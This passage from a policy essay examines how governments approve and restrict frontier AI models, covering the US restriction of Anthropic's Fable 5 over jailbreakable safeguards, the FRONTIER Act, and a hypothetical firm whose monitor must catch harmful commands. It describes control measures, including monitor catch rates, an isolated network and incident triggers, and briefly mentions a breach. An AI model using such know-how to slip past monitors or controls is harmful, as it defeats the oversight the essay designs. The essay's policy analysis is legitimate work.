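Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic's account of this verdict is public. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the verdict is awkward for the government, because the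 old safeguards were in place when Lutnick issued his order.

Finally, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared voluntary standard. These promises were about future conduct, so they weren't evidence that Fable 5 was safe enough on 30 June. Early access would still make a good condition of approval, because officials can tell whether Anthropic has provided it.

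Lutnick's own list of Anthropic's commitments is vaguer. It includes working "diligently" with the government on protocols and standards, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. A lack of diligence would be hard to prove. Yet Lutnick also reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if Anthropic didn't meet its commitments or if circumstances changed, as LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026) reported.

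The government has never published its test results or the standard it applied. In its first letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. A company in Northmere's position could study the case and still not know what block rate would be high enough.

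### A voluntary framework and a compulsory order

Ten days before Lutnick's order, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to rule out licensing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

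That disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models, and Lutnick acted under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Dawn quotes an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other experts questioned whether the power applied, because customers use the models remotely and nobody ships them abroad.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July the administration reportedly cleared it for a broad launch. In August the government reportedly finished its framework but kept the text secret. The argument is persuasive even though no law required OpenAI to wait, because a company that has just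 seen a rival lose its best product for more than two weeks will probably treat a request as an order.

Administration officials blame Anthropic. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem had led to the controls. Several sources said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to the company replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

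The Center for AI Safety offers a better reason for intervening. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so if people could easily get past the safeguards, the public version might be dangerous too. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Even if that is true, an approval system should let officials change their minds when new evidence arrives, but require them to say what that evidence is.

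Critics object mainly to secrecy, unequal treatment and the lack of judicial review. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives early access to one political party's committee but not the other's, or who holds up one company's model while clearing one from a rival his family has invested in. It doesn't claim that either has happened. But the administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, so the suspicion is understandable. Without a published standard, nobody can check whether Anthropic and OpenAI had to meet the same one.

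Anthropic complained that the government's standard, if applied to everyone, would halt nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. That would be true if the standard forbade any jailbreak, but the government never said whether it did. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called the affair an example of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*.

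The government can fairly point out that it resolved the dispute in 18 days and that a formal procedure could have taken longer. The Center for American Progress accepts that officials may sometimes need to restrict a model, but it wants Congress to make that power temporary, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts.

### How an approval stays valid

An approval should end on a fixed date unless the company earns a renewal. Northmere's first approval ran out on 30 June, so the company had to provide new evidence by then. If the approval had had no end date, the regulator would have needed to find grounds for ending it, and the burden of proof would have moved to the government without anyone deciding that it should.

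Some changes are large enough to need review before an approval's end date. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act, a substantial modification is a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Examples include adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights. The definition is rather circular, since a change counts if it needs an assessment, and officials would have 180 days to write proper criteria. It also covers only changes in deployment, which in the bill excludes internal use, so it might not count if Northmere doubled the number of tools its model had when used by its own engineers.

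Northmere's regulator could sort changes more plainly:

| Change | What Northmere must do |
|---|---|
| A software repair that affects no control measure | Record it |
| A new tool, a new group of users, or a different alert setting on the monitor | Retest the measures affected and wait for an answer |
| Further training that adds dangerous abilities | Apply again |
| Publishing the weights | Apply again, and meet a stricter standard |

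Publishing the weights needs a stricter standard because nobody can take them back once they are published. Northmere should also compare each new version with the last one the regulator tested. If it compares each version only with the previous day's, a hundred small changes could add up to a very different model without triggering a test.

Incidents should also trigger a review, and the definition of an incident matters. According to Broadband Breakfast, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents, but only those that occur outside red-teaming or other structured testing. The Hugging Face breach might not have counted, because it began during a test.

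Northmere's triggers should be events that a machine can record, such as any connection out of the isolated network or any hour when the monitor is off. Each could cause a short automatic pause, with no fine for a company that reports the event promptly. Otherwise engineers would have a reason to dispute whether the event had happened.

The regulator needs a plan for when an adequate system fails a repeat test by chance. If Northmere's monitor truly catches 97% of harmful commands, more than the 95% Northmere claims, it would still catch fewer than the required 484 out of 500 in about a third of tests. If one such result ended the approval, the regulator would often shut down a system that met its standard. A sensible response would be to turn off the riskiest tools and run a larger test within two weeks. Northmere can also avoid most of these failures by building a better monitor, because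 one that truly catches 98% would fail only about one test in 40.

### Saying in advance what would restore permission

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would correct several faults in the Fable 5 case. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to issue a written finding with its factual basis and the main reasons. The order would have to describe the source of the risk, any way to fix it, and the criteria for lifting the order. Once the developer met those criteria, the Secretary would have to lift the order.

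An order of this kind for Northmere might read:

> Northmere-4.2 may not install outside software. The regulator will lift this restriction within 14 days of receiving proof that the monitor has flagged at least 484 of 500 new commands chosen by the regulator, and that the servers have recorded no unmonitored commands for 30 days.

Northmere would know what to work on, and a court could tell whether the regulator had kept its word. A company might aim at the test and neglect everything else, but the regulator can reduce this problem by publishing the pass mark and withholding the commands. The regulator would also need the right to issue a new order if it learned of a different danger.

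The bill also sets time limits. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem, and the order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Developers could ask for either kind to be lifted and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would publish final orders, with redactions. A developer that defied an order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. Retraining the model slightly wouldn't avoid the order, which would normally cover modified versions too.

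If this had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to state the facts behind his order and what Anthropic could do about it. He might also have struggled to show an imminent catastrophic risk if weaker models really could find the same flaws. But officials might have avoided these requirements by citing another reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, because the bill requires an emergency order only when they restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

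The bill would not necessarily have been quicker for Anthropic either. A provisional order served on 12 June could have lasted until 27 July, and courts could have reviewed it only on constitutional claims before a final order. These details may change because the sponsors are rewriting the bill. They had not released the full new text by the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

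Anthropic's draft bill would make the government persuade a federal judge before it could halt a model. A judge would probably have asked for the facts missing from Lutnick's letter, and would have been less likely to be suspected of a grudge. But judges need time to hear experts, and a model helping attackers can do a lot of damage in a week. One compromise would let officials suspend a model immediately for 14 days, after which only a judge could extend the suspension. A regulator that grants approvals for six months at a time would rarely need this power, because it could let most weak approvals expire.
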